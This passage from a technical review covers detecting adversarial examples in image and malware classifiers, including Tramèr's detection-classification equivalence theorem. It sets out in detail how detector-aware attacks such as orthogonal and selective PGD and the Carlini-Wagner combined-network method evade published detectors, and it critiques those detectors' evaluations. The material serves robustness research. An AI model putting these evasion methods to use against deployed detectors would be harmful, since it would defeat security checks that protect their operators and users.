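The table shows the approximate, first-order effects of several steps. Each change is the dot product of the step and the relevant gradient, per unit of step size.

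| Attack | Step | Change in classifier's loss | Change in detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the detector | (3, 1) | +10 | +3 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | +7 | +2 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 5 | (−2, 1) | −5 | −2 |
| Orthogonal step | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 |

With λ = 1 the image becomes easier to detect, and with λ = 5 it moves back towards its correct label. Only values between 3 and about 3.33 make the image harder to detect while also moving it away from its correct label. The gradients also change as the image changes, so a value that works at the start may fail later.

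An attack with a poor λ can use up its perturbation budget on the wrong goal, for example by pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the right label. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) calls this perturbation waste and avoids it with selective gradient descent, which works on one goal at a time. Each step follows only the classifier's gradient if the classifier doesn't yet give the attacker's target label, and otherwise only lowers the detector's score.

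Selective steps can still undo each other. In the example, the step (3, 1) raises the detector's score by 3, and the step (−1, 0), which lowers the score by 1, also lowers the classifier's loss by 3. Orthogonal PGD therefore removes the part of each step that affects the other goal. If u is the step the attacker would like to take and v is the gradient for the other goal, the actual step is

u − ( (u · v) / (v · v) ) v

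With u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), this subtracts (3, 0) from u and leaves (0, 1), which raises the loss without changing the detector's score. When the label is already wrong, u is (−1, 0) and v is (3, 1). The result is (−0.1, 0.3), which lowers the score by 0.1 without changing the loss.

The attacker has to use this step unchanged. The usual L∞ version of PGD keeps only the sign of each value, which would turn (−0.1, 0.3) into (−1, 1) and lower the loss by 2. The method also slows down when the goals are strongly opposed, because little of the step remains, and it stops if they are exactly opposed.

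Bryniarski and colleagues tested the orthogonal attack on four previously unbroken detectors, and the selective attack on three of them. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the classifier during training, so that attacks tend to produce activations the defence can detect. Dense-Layer-Analysis, described earlier, trains a second network on the classifier's dense-layer activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a copy that receives a transformed image. SPAM measures how neighbouring pixels differ, a technique borrowed from methods for finding hidden messages in images. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at an FPR of 5%, with an L∞ budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255.

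| Detector | Originally reported | Orthogonal | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | at most 13% | 37% | 83% |
| SID | at most 9% | 93% | 91% |
| SPAM | 3% | 99% | not run |

At the usual budget, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Even when the detectors' thresholds were strict enough to reject half of clean images, it succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time. These attacks were targeted, so each had to produce a specific wrong label chosen at random, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

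The SPAM result is slightly weaker evidence, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network in place of its original final classifier. For the honeypot defence and Dense-Layer-Analysis, the original developers confirmed that the attacks worked. The Dense-Layer-Analysis row shows why testing with one attack isn't enough. The orthogonal version succeeded only 37% of the time, less than half the rate of the simpler version. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their method without adapting it to the detector.

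### Signs that an attack was too weak

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest a gradient-based attack has got stuck:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with full access.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
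- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate.

Two of these appeared in earlier sections. *GraphRectify* had its highest AUC against a 100-step attack and its lowest against FGSM. The original detector-aware attack on LID never succeeded, even though it could change the input by any amount.

The list was written for classifiers, but it works for detectors if "success" means getting a wrong label past the detector. It doesn't cover attacks that optimise perfectly but fail because their objective is wrong, as happened in the original evaluations of the log-odds test, Yu and colleagues' detector and PASA. No number of failed attacks proves that a detector can't be bypassed, because a single new attack could still succeed.

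### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner ran the first broad test of this kind, on ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, mainly because the original tests had used weak attacks such as FGSM and JSMA.

Metzen and colleagues' detector, for example, is a small network that reads the classifier's hidden layers. It caught 99% of images from those two attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%.

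For detectors that are themselves neural networks, they combined the detector and the classifier into one network with an extra class, "adversarial". If D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image, the extra class gets the logit

(D + 1) · (largest class logit)

For the attacked image with logits (1, 7, 2), a D of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 10.5, so the combined network classifies the image as "adversarial". If D is −0.5, the extra logit is only 3.5 and the network outputs "dog". The attacker can run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the combined network with "dog" as the target, and any successful attack also evades the detector.

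The table shows how they changed the attack for five of the detectors. The attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change the image, so the table also gives the average change it needed, measured as L2 distance, without and with the detector.

| Detector | Unaware attack | Change to the attack | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network trained on clean and attacked images | 98% caught on MNIST | Combine both networks | 2.05 → 2.31 (MNIST) |
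| Network reading hidden layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10, at 28% FPR | Combine both networks | 0.169 → 0.227 (CIFAR-10) |
| Density of clean images around the last hidden layer's activations | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Add a penalty for unlikely activations | 2.05 → 3.81 (MNIST) |
| Disagreement when random units are switched off (dropout) | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Fool many random versions at once | 2.05 → 3.68 (MNIST) |
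| Blurring the image | Wrong label removed from 80% of low-confidence examples | Treat the blur as an extra layer | No increase |

The density detector's results depended heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, it failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it, because 80% of adversarial images had activations that looked more typical than those of the original images. On MNIST, the attacker had to change images enough for people to start noticing in order to evade it.

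Another detector relied on the border pixels in MNIST images being almost always black. It split images into components, and adversarial digits had unusual values in the least important ones, which mostly describe those pixels. Ordinary attacks brighten the border pixels slightly, but an attacker who knows this could leave them black. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and normal images showed no detectable difference in these components.

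Dropout was the most effective of the ten detectors, and a careless test would have been most misleading for it. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the combined-network method, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the attack's failure to the detector's uncertainty score, which uses probabilities. These can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single weight in the attack's loss worked well. They then sampled several versions of the network with different units switched off and attacked them all together using logits, which succeeded 98% of the time.

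On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector increased the L2 change an attacker needed about fivefold, to 1.1. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 still allows a larger change, with an L2 distance of about 1.7 if all 3,072 values change by the full amount. Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction for future work. Attackers later defeated the log-odds test, which also uses randomness, by averaging over the noise.

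Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective, and suggested that an attack that can fool one network can probably fool two. Seven of the ten detectors they tested had no public code, so they had to rebuild them, and their versions may differ from the originals.

### Simple scores under direct attack

Several detectors in this report still have no detector-aware test, but a recent comparison shows how simple scores perform under one. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four baseline detectors and their own trained verifier. They aimed each attack at the detector being tested, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and kept only images that made the classifier give a chosen wrong label. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

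| Detector | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2.7% | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Energy | 1.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance | 0.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.0% | 0.0% | 98.0% |
| Trained verifier | 79.1% | 38.8% | 57.2% |

The diagonal Mahalanobis detector is a simplified version that accounts for how much each unit varies but ignores how units vary together. The bypass rate is measured at each detector's own threshold, which explains small mismatches with the true-positive rate (TPR) column.

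The attacks on the simple scores cut their AUCs to 3% or less, which means that nearly all the attacked images scored as safer than a typical clean image. Reversing the detector to flag low scores would turn an AUC of 3% into 97%, but only against an attacker who didn't know about the reversal. An attacker who did know would aim for a score in the middle of the clean range.

A very low AUC also shows that the attack lowered the scores more than it needed to, since an image only has to score below the threshold to evade the detector. An attacker who lowered every score to just under the threshold would evade the detector every time and still leave a high AUC, as with detector B in the previous section's example. The activation detector shows part of this pattern on STL-10, where its AUC was 37% but its bypass rate was 100%. A high AUC in a detector-aware test is therefore weak evidence that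 the detector resists the attack, unless the paper also reports the bypass rate at a fixed FPR.

### Training on detector-aware attacks

The verifier is a second classifier that starts as a copy of the original. Its score is one minus the probability it gives to the original classifier's answer. If the original classifier labels an attacked image of a cat "dog", and the verifier gives "cat" 70%, "dog" 20% and "truck" 10%, the score is 0.8. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set from clean images. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.6, the attacker has to find an image that the classifier labels "dog" and for which the verifier gives "dog" more than 40%.

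Every update of the verifier uses new adversarial examples made to fool its current version. Seven steps of PGD push the classifier towards a wrong label and the verifier away from the right one. The verifier learns to recover the original label from these images. It also trains on clean images, with an extra loss term that keeps its outputs close to those of the original classifier.

*Learning to Verify* also reports results for the verifier without this training. The AUC under PGD fell from 81.7% to 1.0%, and the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%, which is no better than the simple scores. Since the four baselines had no comparable training, the gap in the table doesn't show that a second network gives a better signal than logits or activations.

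The paper's other new component, the activation signature, made detection worse. A signature describes the typical activations for a class, and the training attack uses it to make adversarial examples whose activations also look normal. Removing signatures raised the AUC from 79.1% to 83.2% and lowered the bypass rate from 57.2% to 51.1%. Signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images, to 85.7%, but this was still below the original classifier's 93.4%.

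Training a detector on attacks against itself is an older idea. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes it as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it. Neither side can solve its problem exactly, so both the training and the test rely on approximate attacks such as PGD. If the training attack is weak, the detector learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in classifiers, where several defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone because the new idea weakened the training attacks.

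Training also doesn't always work. Hosseini and colleagues retrained their small logit-based detector 25 times, and it still caught only 2.9% of new attacks. Part of the difference may be that their detector could use only a few logits, while the verifier receives the whole image and training can change all its features.

The verifier's bypass rate was almost the same under three L∞ attacks: 57.2% for ordinary PGD, 57.5% for a version with adaptive steps, and 57.1% for AutoAttack images refined with PGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as a sign that the verifier has learned something general about L∞ attacks, but all three attacks are closely related to the PGD used in training, and the last one ends with PGD. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report one result for each attack, without varying the weight between the two goals, and they did not try orthogonal PGD.

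The L2 attack was far more successful, bypassing the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 3.0. The AUC was 64.5%, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, the verifier caught only 2.7% of attacked ones. An attack that lowers the score just enough to avoid detection would produce this pattern.

They describe the result as a limit on robustness across types of perturbation, but the size of the budget may matter just as much. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ budget allows an L2 change of at most about 1.7, so an L2 budget of 3.0 permits every change the L∞ attacker could make and many larger ones. SVHN images are the same size, and the bypass rate there was 94.5%. STL-10 images are 96 × 96 pixels, so at full size the L∞ budget allows an L2 change of up to 5.2, well above the L2 budget of 3.0. There, the L2 attack did worse than the L∞ one, with a bypass rate of 37.6%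 against 51.3%. Testing several L2 budgets on one dataset would separate the effect of the norm from that of the budget.

### Recovery and logit testing under attack

Yun and colleagues trained their detector only on clean images, so detector-aware training does not protect it. The detector combines Recovery Testing, which checks whether the early layers fit the last hidden one, with a test of the output's stability. They attacked it in two ways on a CIFAR-10 residual network.

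BEYOND, a detector by He and colleagues, compares an image with altered copies of itself. The first attack was orthogonal PGD. The table gives the robust accuracy with detection at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Budget 0.01 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and logit testing | 75.4% | 33.7% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% |
| Dense-Layer-Analysis | 62.6% | 0% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0% |

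The combination helped. With either test alone, robust accuracy at the larger budget was about 17%, half of what the two achieved together.

The figures for Dense-Layer-Analysis and SID are exactly one minus the success rates that Bryniarski and colleagues reported for their targeted orthogonal attack. At a budget of 0.01, the selective attack would leave Dense-Layer-Analysis with 17%, compared with 62.6% under the orthogonal attack. An attack that accepts any wrong label might leave it with even less. At 8/255, both the orthogonal and selective attacks leave it with 0%, so the conclusion there doesn't change.

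In their other test, Yun and colleagues used PGD on the weighted objective from step 2, with λ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. One part of the detector converts scores to percentiles, which change in jumps, so they used BPDA to approximate its gradient. At an FPR of 5%, robust accuracy was 23.4%, 22.6% and 20.7% respectively. This attack was stronger than orthogonal PGD, even though orthogonal PGD was designed to improve on weighted sums. Attacking the combined score also worked better than attacking either component alone.

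Even these figures may be too high. Robust accuracy was lowest at the largest λ they tried, so a larger one might lower it further. At λ = 1, its standard deviation across the five runs was 8 points. If the runs differed only in their random starting points, an attacker could use all five and keep whichever image worked. Each run had only 50 steps, whereas *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* used between 100 and 10,000. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the attack puts their detector under substantial stress, and list stronger optimisation and more restarts as future work.

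They also measured how far the attacker's two goals conflict, using the cosine between the direction that raises the classifier's loss and the direction that lowers the recovery score. For clean images the median was −0.03, so the goals were almost unrelated. For images that PGD had already pushed to a wrong label, it was −0.76, and the goals conflicted in 99.8% of cases.

This is an obstacle for a weighted sum, but the attacker may still be able to reach both goals. With a cosine of −0.76, removing the part of the step that would hurt the classifier goal leaves about 65% of the step's length. In the two-pixel example, the cosine is −0.95 and only 32% remains. The measurement also comes from images made by an attack that ignored the detector, and a good detector-aware attack might take a different route from the start.

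Their check with a gradient-free attack provides little evidence about the detector. They used SimBA, which changes the image in small steps and keeps the changes that help, with 1,000 queries per image. It reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, while the system with the detector kept 97.6% at an FPR of 5%. But SimBA queried only the classifier's output, which made it a detector-unaware attack, so the result could not show whether the detector's gradients had misled the other attacks. Testing that would require SimBA to search for images that both fool the classifier and lower the detector's score.

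## Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier detection can be than robust classification. Anyone with a detector that withstands every attack within a distance ε can use it to build a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. This classifier would be far too slow to use, but the result helps in judging whether a claim about a detector is believable.

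### The theorem

Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that takes an image and returns either a label or a rejection. The system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x with correct label y if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it y.
- For every image within distance ε of x, it either returns y or rejects the image.

Robust accuracy with detection is then the share of clean images on which both conditions hold. A false alarm on a clean image counts as a failure, since otherwise a system that rejected everything would score 100%. A classifier without a detector can't reject anything, so it is robust on x only if it assigns the label y to every image within the given distance of x.

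The theorem is that if the system has a robust accuracy with detection of p at distance ε, then the following classifier has a robust accuracy of at least p at distance ε/2:

1. Run the system on the input. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 of the input for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

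This classifier is also at least as accurate on clean images as the original system, because it copies every label the system gives.

### Why the search finds the right label

Suppose the system is robust on x, and an attacker changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, it must label x̂ as y, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the system rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted image, because x itself is one and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different accepted image x′ first, but x′ can't be far from x:

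d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system correctly labels every image it accepts within ε of x, so it gives x′ the label y too. The classifier therefore uses the random label only for images on which the system wasn't robust.

For example, suppose that inputs are points on a line, a clean cat is at 10, and an attacker can move an input by up to ε = 4. The system returns "cat" up to 11 and "dog" from 15 onwards, and rejects everything in between. The system is robust on this cat because the attacker can move the input no further than 14, where the system still rejects it.

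Now suppose the attacker can move the input by only 2, and moves it to 12. The system rejects it, so the new classifier searches from 10 to 14. The only accepted points in that range lie between 10 and 11, and the system labels them all "cat". If the attacker could move the input by 3, to 13, the search would run from 11 to 15 and could find either the "cat" at 11 or the "dog" at 15. This is why the guarantee covers only half the distance.

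Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, but can correct only one, by picking the nearest valid message.

### From a classifier back to a detector

Tramèr also proved the reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a developer can build a system robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. On the line, a classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 13 becomes the system from the example, which rejects inputs between 11 and 15.

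This system accepts a wrong label for an attacked image only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε/2 of that image, including the point halfway back to the clean image. The halfway point is also within ε/2 of the clean image, so the classifier labels it correctly and the system rejects the attacked image. The system also rejects clean images near a decision boundary, which lowers its clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy.

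Published results for certified defences, whose robust accuracy is mathematically proven, fit this equivalence closely. In Tramèr's comparison on CIFAR-10, a certified classifier has a robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector has 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures are 33% and 32%.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detectors, and it doesn't account for the amount of computation required. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. In an ordinary digital image, each value has up to nine possible settings within 4/255 of its current one, so an exhaustive search could involve about 10²⁹³¹ images. A gradient-based search might be much faster at finding an image that the detector accepts, but it might also get stuck.

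Tramèr considers the result informative despite the computation it requires, because the construction needs no extra training data. Robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computing power. Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images, can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does much worse on new ones. Nobody has shown how to close that gap with computation alone, so a detector that implied a far more robust classifier would be a major discovery. Tramèr acknowledges that more computation might still help.

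The theorem also ignores how much computation an attack requires. A single image within the budget that evades the detector counts as a failure, even if no attacker could find it. A detector might therefore be useful in practice without being robust in this sense. A detector that catches only common attacks designed without the detector in mind might also be useful, but the theorem applies only to detectors that handle every image within the budget.

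The guarantee doesn't cover attacks beyond the stated budget or most adversarial patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and this measure doesn't satisfy the inequality in the proof. For example, two small patches in opposite corners don't add up to one patch of twice the size.

The theorem also assumes that the system judges each image separately. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) combines rejection with transduction, in which the defender can use the whole set of test inputs before answering. It cites earlier work proving that, for certain problems, this combination gives guarantees that are otherwise impossible, although the earlier method did poorly in practice against a strong attack. The offline detector of Lyons Keenan and colleagues is also outside the theorem because it scores all its test images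 together.

The proof also applies to detectors based on provenance graphs, if they score one image at a time. It uses only which images the system accepts and how it labels them, and for a fixed classifier the graph is a function of the image. A graph detector robust at 8/255 would therefore imply a classifier robust at 4/255, just as a detector reading only the logits would. The extra information in the graph might make a robust detector easier to build, but it does not change this implication.

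### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For those that reported only error rates, he subtracted the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of attacks missed and the classifier's clean error from 100%. The result is a lower bound on the claimed robust accuracy, because one image can count towards several of these errors.

One CIFAR-10 detector, for example, had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, and flagged at most 20% of clean images. Its claimed robust accuracy with detection was therefore at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that L2 budget.

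The table shows his results for detectors discussed in earlier sections.

| Detector | Dataset and budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Log-odds noise test | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
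| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Masking important pixels (Jha and colleagues) | ImageNet, L∞ of 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| Noise and step counts (Yu and colleagues) | ImageNet, L∞ of 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the best one known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The implied robustness was so high mainly because most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case, but some of the developers may not have meant to claim that much.

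A detector that passes this check may still fail. The log-odds test is one of the two that passed, but detector-aware attacks later cut its detection rate to almost zero. The check is also of little use when a paper already reports weak results, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far do for their verifier.

### The combined result of Yun and colleagues

Yun and colleagues also combined their detector with an adversarially trained classifier. This raised robust accuracy from 21–23% to 93.3–93.6% against their weighted detector-aware attack, at a budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%.

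The implied classifier's robust accuracy at 4/255 is lower than 93%, because that figure covers only images that the original classifier labelled correctly before the attack, and it ignores false alarms on clean images. Suppose the original classifier gets 880 of 1,000 clean images right. The attack beats the system on 6.7% of these, or 59, which leaves 821. The detector also rejects about 50 clean images. If all of these are among the 821, 771 are left, so the implied robust accuracy is between 77% and 82%.

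The result therefore depends on the classifier's clean accuracy, which Yun and colleagues don't give alongside these figures. *SORA* (2026), which describes a fast form of adversarial training, suggests a plausible range, with clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 79.9% after training at 8/255 and 87.9% after training at 4/255. The last row of the table uses the accuracy of Yun and colleagues' ordinary classifier. That figure is probably too high, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy.

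| Clean accuracy | Implied robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70% to 75% |
| 88% | 77% to 82% |
| 92.5% | 81% to 86% |

The current record at 4/255 is hard to establish because most work on CIFAR-10 uses 8/255, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes. Tramèr gives about 79% for the best model in 2021 trained without extra data, and today's best is probably higher. The combined result is certain to beat 79% only if the classifier's clean accuracy is above 90%, and cannot beat 79% if the clean accuracy is below about 85%.

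Another experiment by Yun and colleagues suggests that the clean accuracy was below 90%. In that experiment, the detector raised an adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy over all images from 55.9% to 83.1%. If this was the same classifier under the same conditions, its clean accuracy was at most 89%, because 93.3% of anything higher would be more than 83.1%. The combined result therefore doesn't clearly imply a new record.

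The combined result is more surprising when compared with other fast-trained classifiers. The *SORA* classifier had 87.9% clean accuracy and 66.9% robust accuracy at 4/255 against ten-step PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 62.1% robust accuracy against AutoAttack for a classifier with 85.7% clean accuracy. At those clean accuracies, the combined result would imply robust accuracies of at least 77% and 75%, respectively. Slower training methods produce more robust classifiers than these two, but Yun and colleagues used a network with only 1.7 million parameters, so coming close to the 2021 record would be impressive.

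A gap like this could mean that the detector and classifier together achieve something new, or that the attack was too weak. Measured robust accuracy can depend heavily on the attack. At 8/255, one classifier in *Catastrophic Overfitting* had a robust accuracy of 51.3% against 50-step PGD but only 42.4% against AutoAttack.

Yun and colleagues' results at looser thresholds also suggest that the attack was weak. When the attack gave the detector's score its highest weight, λ = 1, raising the FPR from 5% to 20% increased robust accuracy only from 93.32% to 93.43%. Nearly every image that fooled the classifier and passed the detector at 5% FPR therefore had a score well below the detection threshold. On the other images, the attack may also have kept lowering scores that already passed while the classifier still gave the right label.

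Reducing λ to 0.25 made the attack slightly less successful, so a smaller fixed weight doesn't solve the problem. A better test would be the selective attack of Bryniarski and colleagues, which targets the detector's score only while the label is already wrong. Reporting how often each attack changed the label would also help show how much of the 93% comes from the detector and how much from the classifier.

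## Comparing provenance graphs with layer-local detectors

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues expect a provenance-graph detector to catch more attacks in practice than other detectors, which Tramèr's theorem doesn't rule out. They hypothesise that an adversarial change disturbs how activity flows through the whole network, so a detector that follows this flow should catch attacks that a detector using a single signal would miss. It should also depend less on how an attack works, and so transfer better to unfamiliar attacks.

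Both claims are comparative, so a high detection rate for provenance graphs supports them only if detectors using logits, gradients or saliency maps do worse on the same attacks.

### What the experiments found

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues tested three classifiers. One is a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of about 95%. The other two are fully connected malware detectors. One uses EMBER, a dataset of features taken from program files, and has an accuracy of 94.56%. The other uses Cuckoo traces, which record what programs do when they run, and has an accuracy of 95.48%.

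Six attacks targeted the CIFAR-10 classifier. FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR are white-box attacks. APGD-DLR is AutoAttack's version of PGD with the ratio of logit differences as its loss. The black-box attacks are Square, SPSA and SIT. SPSA estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs on randomly changed copies of the image. SIT transforms parts of the image while building the attack, so the result is more likely to fool other networks too.

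For each attack, they trained a detector on 800 clean and 800 attacked images and tested it on another 200 of each.

| Attack | Accuracy | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.75% | 99.45% | 91.0% |
| PGD | 97.75% | 99.56% | 90.5% |
| APGD-DLR | 97.50% | 99.68% | 89.0% |
| Square | 98.00% | 99.85% | 98.0% |
| SPSA | 98.50% | 99.88% | 97.0% |
| SIT | 99.00% | 99.98% | 99.0% |

These results are strong, but the detector still missed about one in ten white-box images at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The accuracies come from a looser threshold. For FGSM, the reported precision and recall correspond to 5 missed attacks and 8 false alarms, an FPR of 4%.

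Each malware classifier was tested against one attack, Emb-att for EMBER and Bit-Flip for Cuckoo. The detector's accuracy and AUC were 100% for both. The paper also lists a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0% at an FPR of 1%, which can't be right, because an AUC of 100% means every attacked input scored above every clean one. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues say this TPR figure becomes unreliable when the scores separate almost perfectly. They also describe the malware results as narrower evidence than the image results. Both attacks change a program's list of features, not the program itself, so the altered features may not correspond to malware that can run.

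Next, they trained one detector on all six image attacks together. Its accuracy was 99.75% on four of them and 100% on the other two, SPSA and SIT. They point out that this result shows only that one detector can handle several known attacks.

To test transfer, they trained a detector on the white-box attacks and tested it on the black-box ones, then did the reverse.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
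|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | FGSM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Black-box attacks | PGD | 96.67% | 99.89% | 96.67% |
| Black-box attacks | APGD-DLR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| White-box attacks | Square | 98.33% | 99.89% | 96.67% |
| White-box attacks | SPSA | 98.33% | 99.78% | 93.33% |
| White-box attacks | SIT | 98.33% | 100% | 100% |

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues call this their strongest evidence. It does test unseen attacks, and LID and the latent neighbourhood graph lost far more performance in some of the transfer tests described earlier. But all six attacks limit the maximum change to each pixel value, and none searches for the smallest change that works. ML-LOO also transferred well, but only between similar attacks. Adding Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool would show whether provenance graphs have the same limitation.

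### The comparison with CIGA

CIGA, which keeps only the units that relevance propagation marks as important, is the only other detector in the experiments. The table gives what the paper calls the detection rate on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIGA | Provenance graph |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.49% | 99.75% |
| PGD | 90.09% | 99.75% |
| APGD-DLR | 90.01% | 99.75% |
| SPSA | 93.56% | 98.89% |
| SIT | 95.62% | 98.33% |
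| Square | 94.16% | 98.61% |

The two detectors probably weren't trained on the same kind of data. The 99.75% entries match the accuracy of the detector trained on all six attacks, including the ones in the test. According to Ben Hmida and colleagues in *DeepProv*, CIGA fits one-class classifiers to clean inputs. In the earlier example with ten independent signals, training on the attack raised the TPR from 49% to 91% using the same signals, so the difference in training alone could easily explain a ten-point gap on PGD.

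It's also unclear what the table measures. A detection rate is normally a TPR, but 99.75% was the jointly trained detector's accuracy on those three attacks. Its TPR was 99.50%. The SIT figure matches the accuracy in the transfer test, and the SPSA and Square figures match none of the other results. The table gives no FPR for CIGA, which could have caught more attacks with a looser threshold.

Even a fair win over CIGA would show only that one graph detector beats another. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues don't test any detector that uses logits, gradients or saliency maps, the signals they criticise in their introduction. They acknowledge that they need a broader comparison with detectors that don't use graphs. But they still claim in their list of contributions that provenance captures dependencies "not accessible to layer-local methods", and no experiment in the paper tests that claim.

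### Changes large enough to see

The CIFAR-10 attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the usual budget of 8/255. Two neighbouring pixels with a value of 0.5 could become 0.8 and 0.2, compared with about 0.53 and 0.47 under the usual budget. Changes this large can cover a patch of plain sky with obvious speckle.

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues chose a budget of 0.3 to test whether provenance graphs still separate clean and attacked images after a substantial change. A budget this large makes images harder to classify correctly but often makes attacks easier to detect. PASA, from Bhusal and colleagues, usually did better as the budget grew, although Yu and colleagues' detector did worse. The results at 0.3 are therefore a poor guide to performance at 8/255.

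The large budget also makes it hard to say what the detector learned. If the speckle is strong enough, a simple measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ might separate the two groups without using the classifier. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, because a detector that flags noisy images the classifier still labels correctly is probably responding to the noise rather than the attack.

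### How much the test sets can show

A detector that flags two of 200 clean test images has a measured FPR of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true FPR runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. For a service that receives a million clean inputs, that range means roughly 3,000 to 36,000 false alarms.

The transfer tests seem to be much smaller. The paper doesn't give their size, but every accuracy and TPR in the table is consistent with 30 clean and 30 attacked images per row. The AUCs are consistent with this too. Thirty images of each kind make 900 pairs of one clean and one attacked image. Ranking one pair wrongly gives an AUC of 99.89%, and ranking two wrongly gives 99.78%, the figure for SPSA.

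If this is right, an FPR of 1% or less in these tests requires zero false alarms, and zero false alarms in 30 images is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 11%. The detector caught 28 of 30 PGD examples, a recall of 93.33% with a 95% interval from about 79% to 98%.

The small samples may also explain why a detector trained without FGSM scored 100% on it in the transfer test, while the one trained on FGSM scored 96.75%. A detector with a true accuracy of 96.75% would classify 60 images without a mistake about 14% of the time, so the difference could be chance. The first detector may also have had more training data.

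Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues published the graphs with their code, so anyone can download them to check the results. The files have training and validation folders but no test folder. If the same validation images were used both to choose the final version of a detector and to measure its accuracy, the reported accuracy would be somewhat too high. According to the paper, the training, validation and test sets never share an input, so the published files may leave out one of the sets.

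### An earlier test against layer-based detectors

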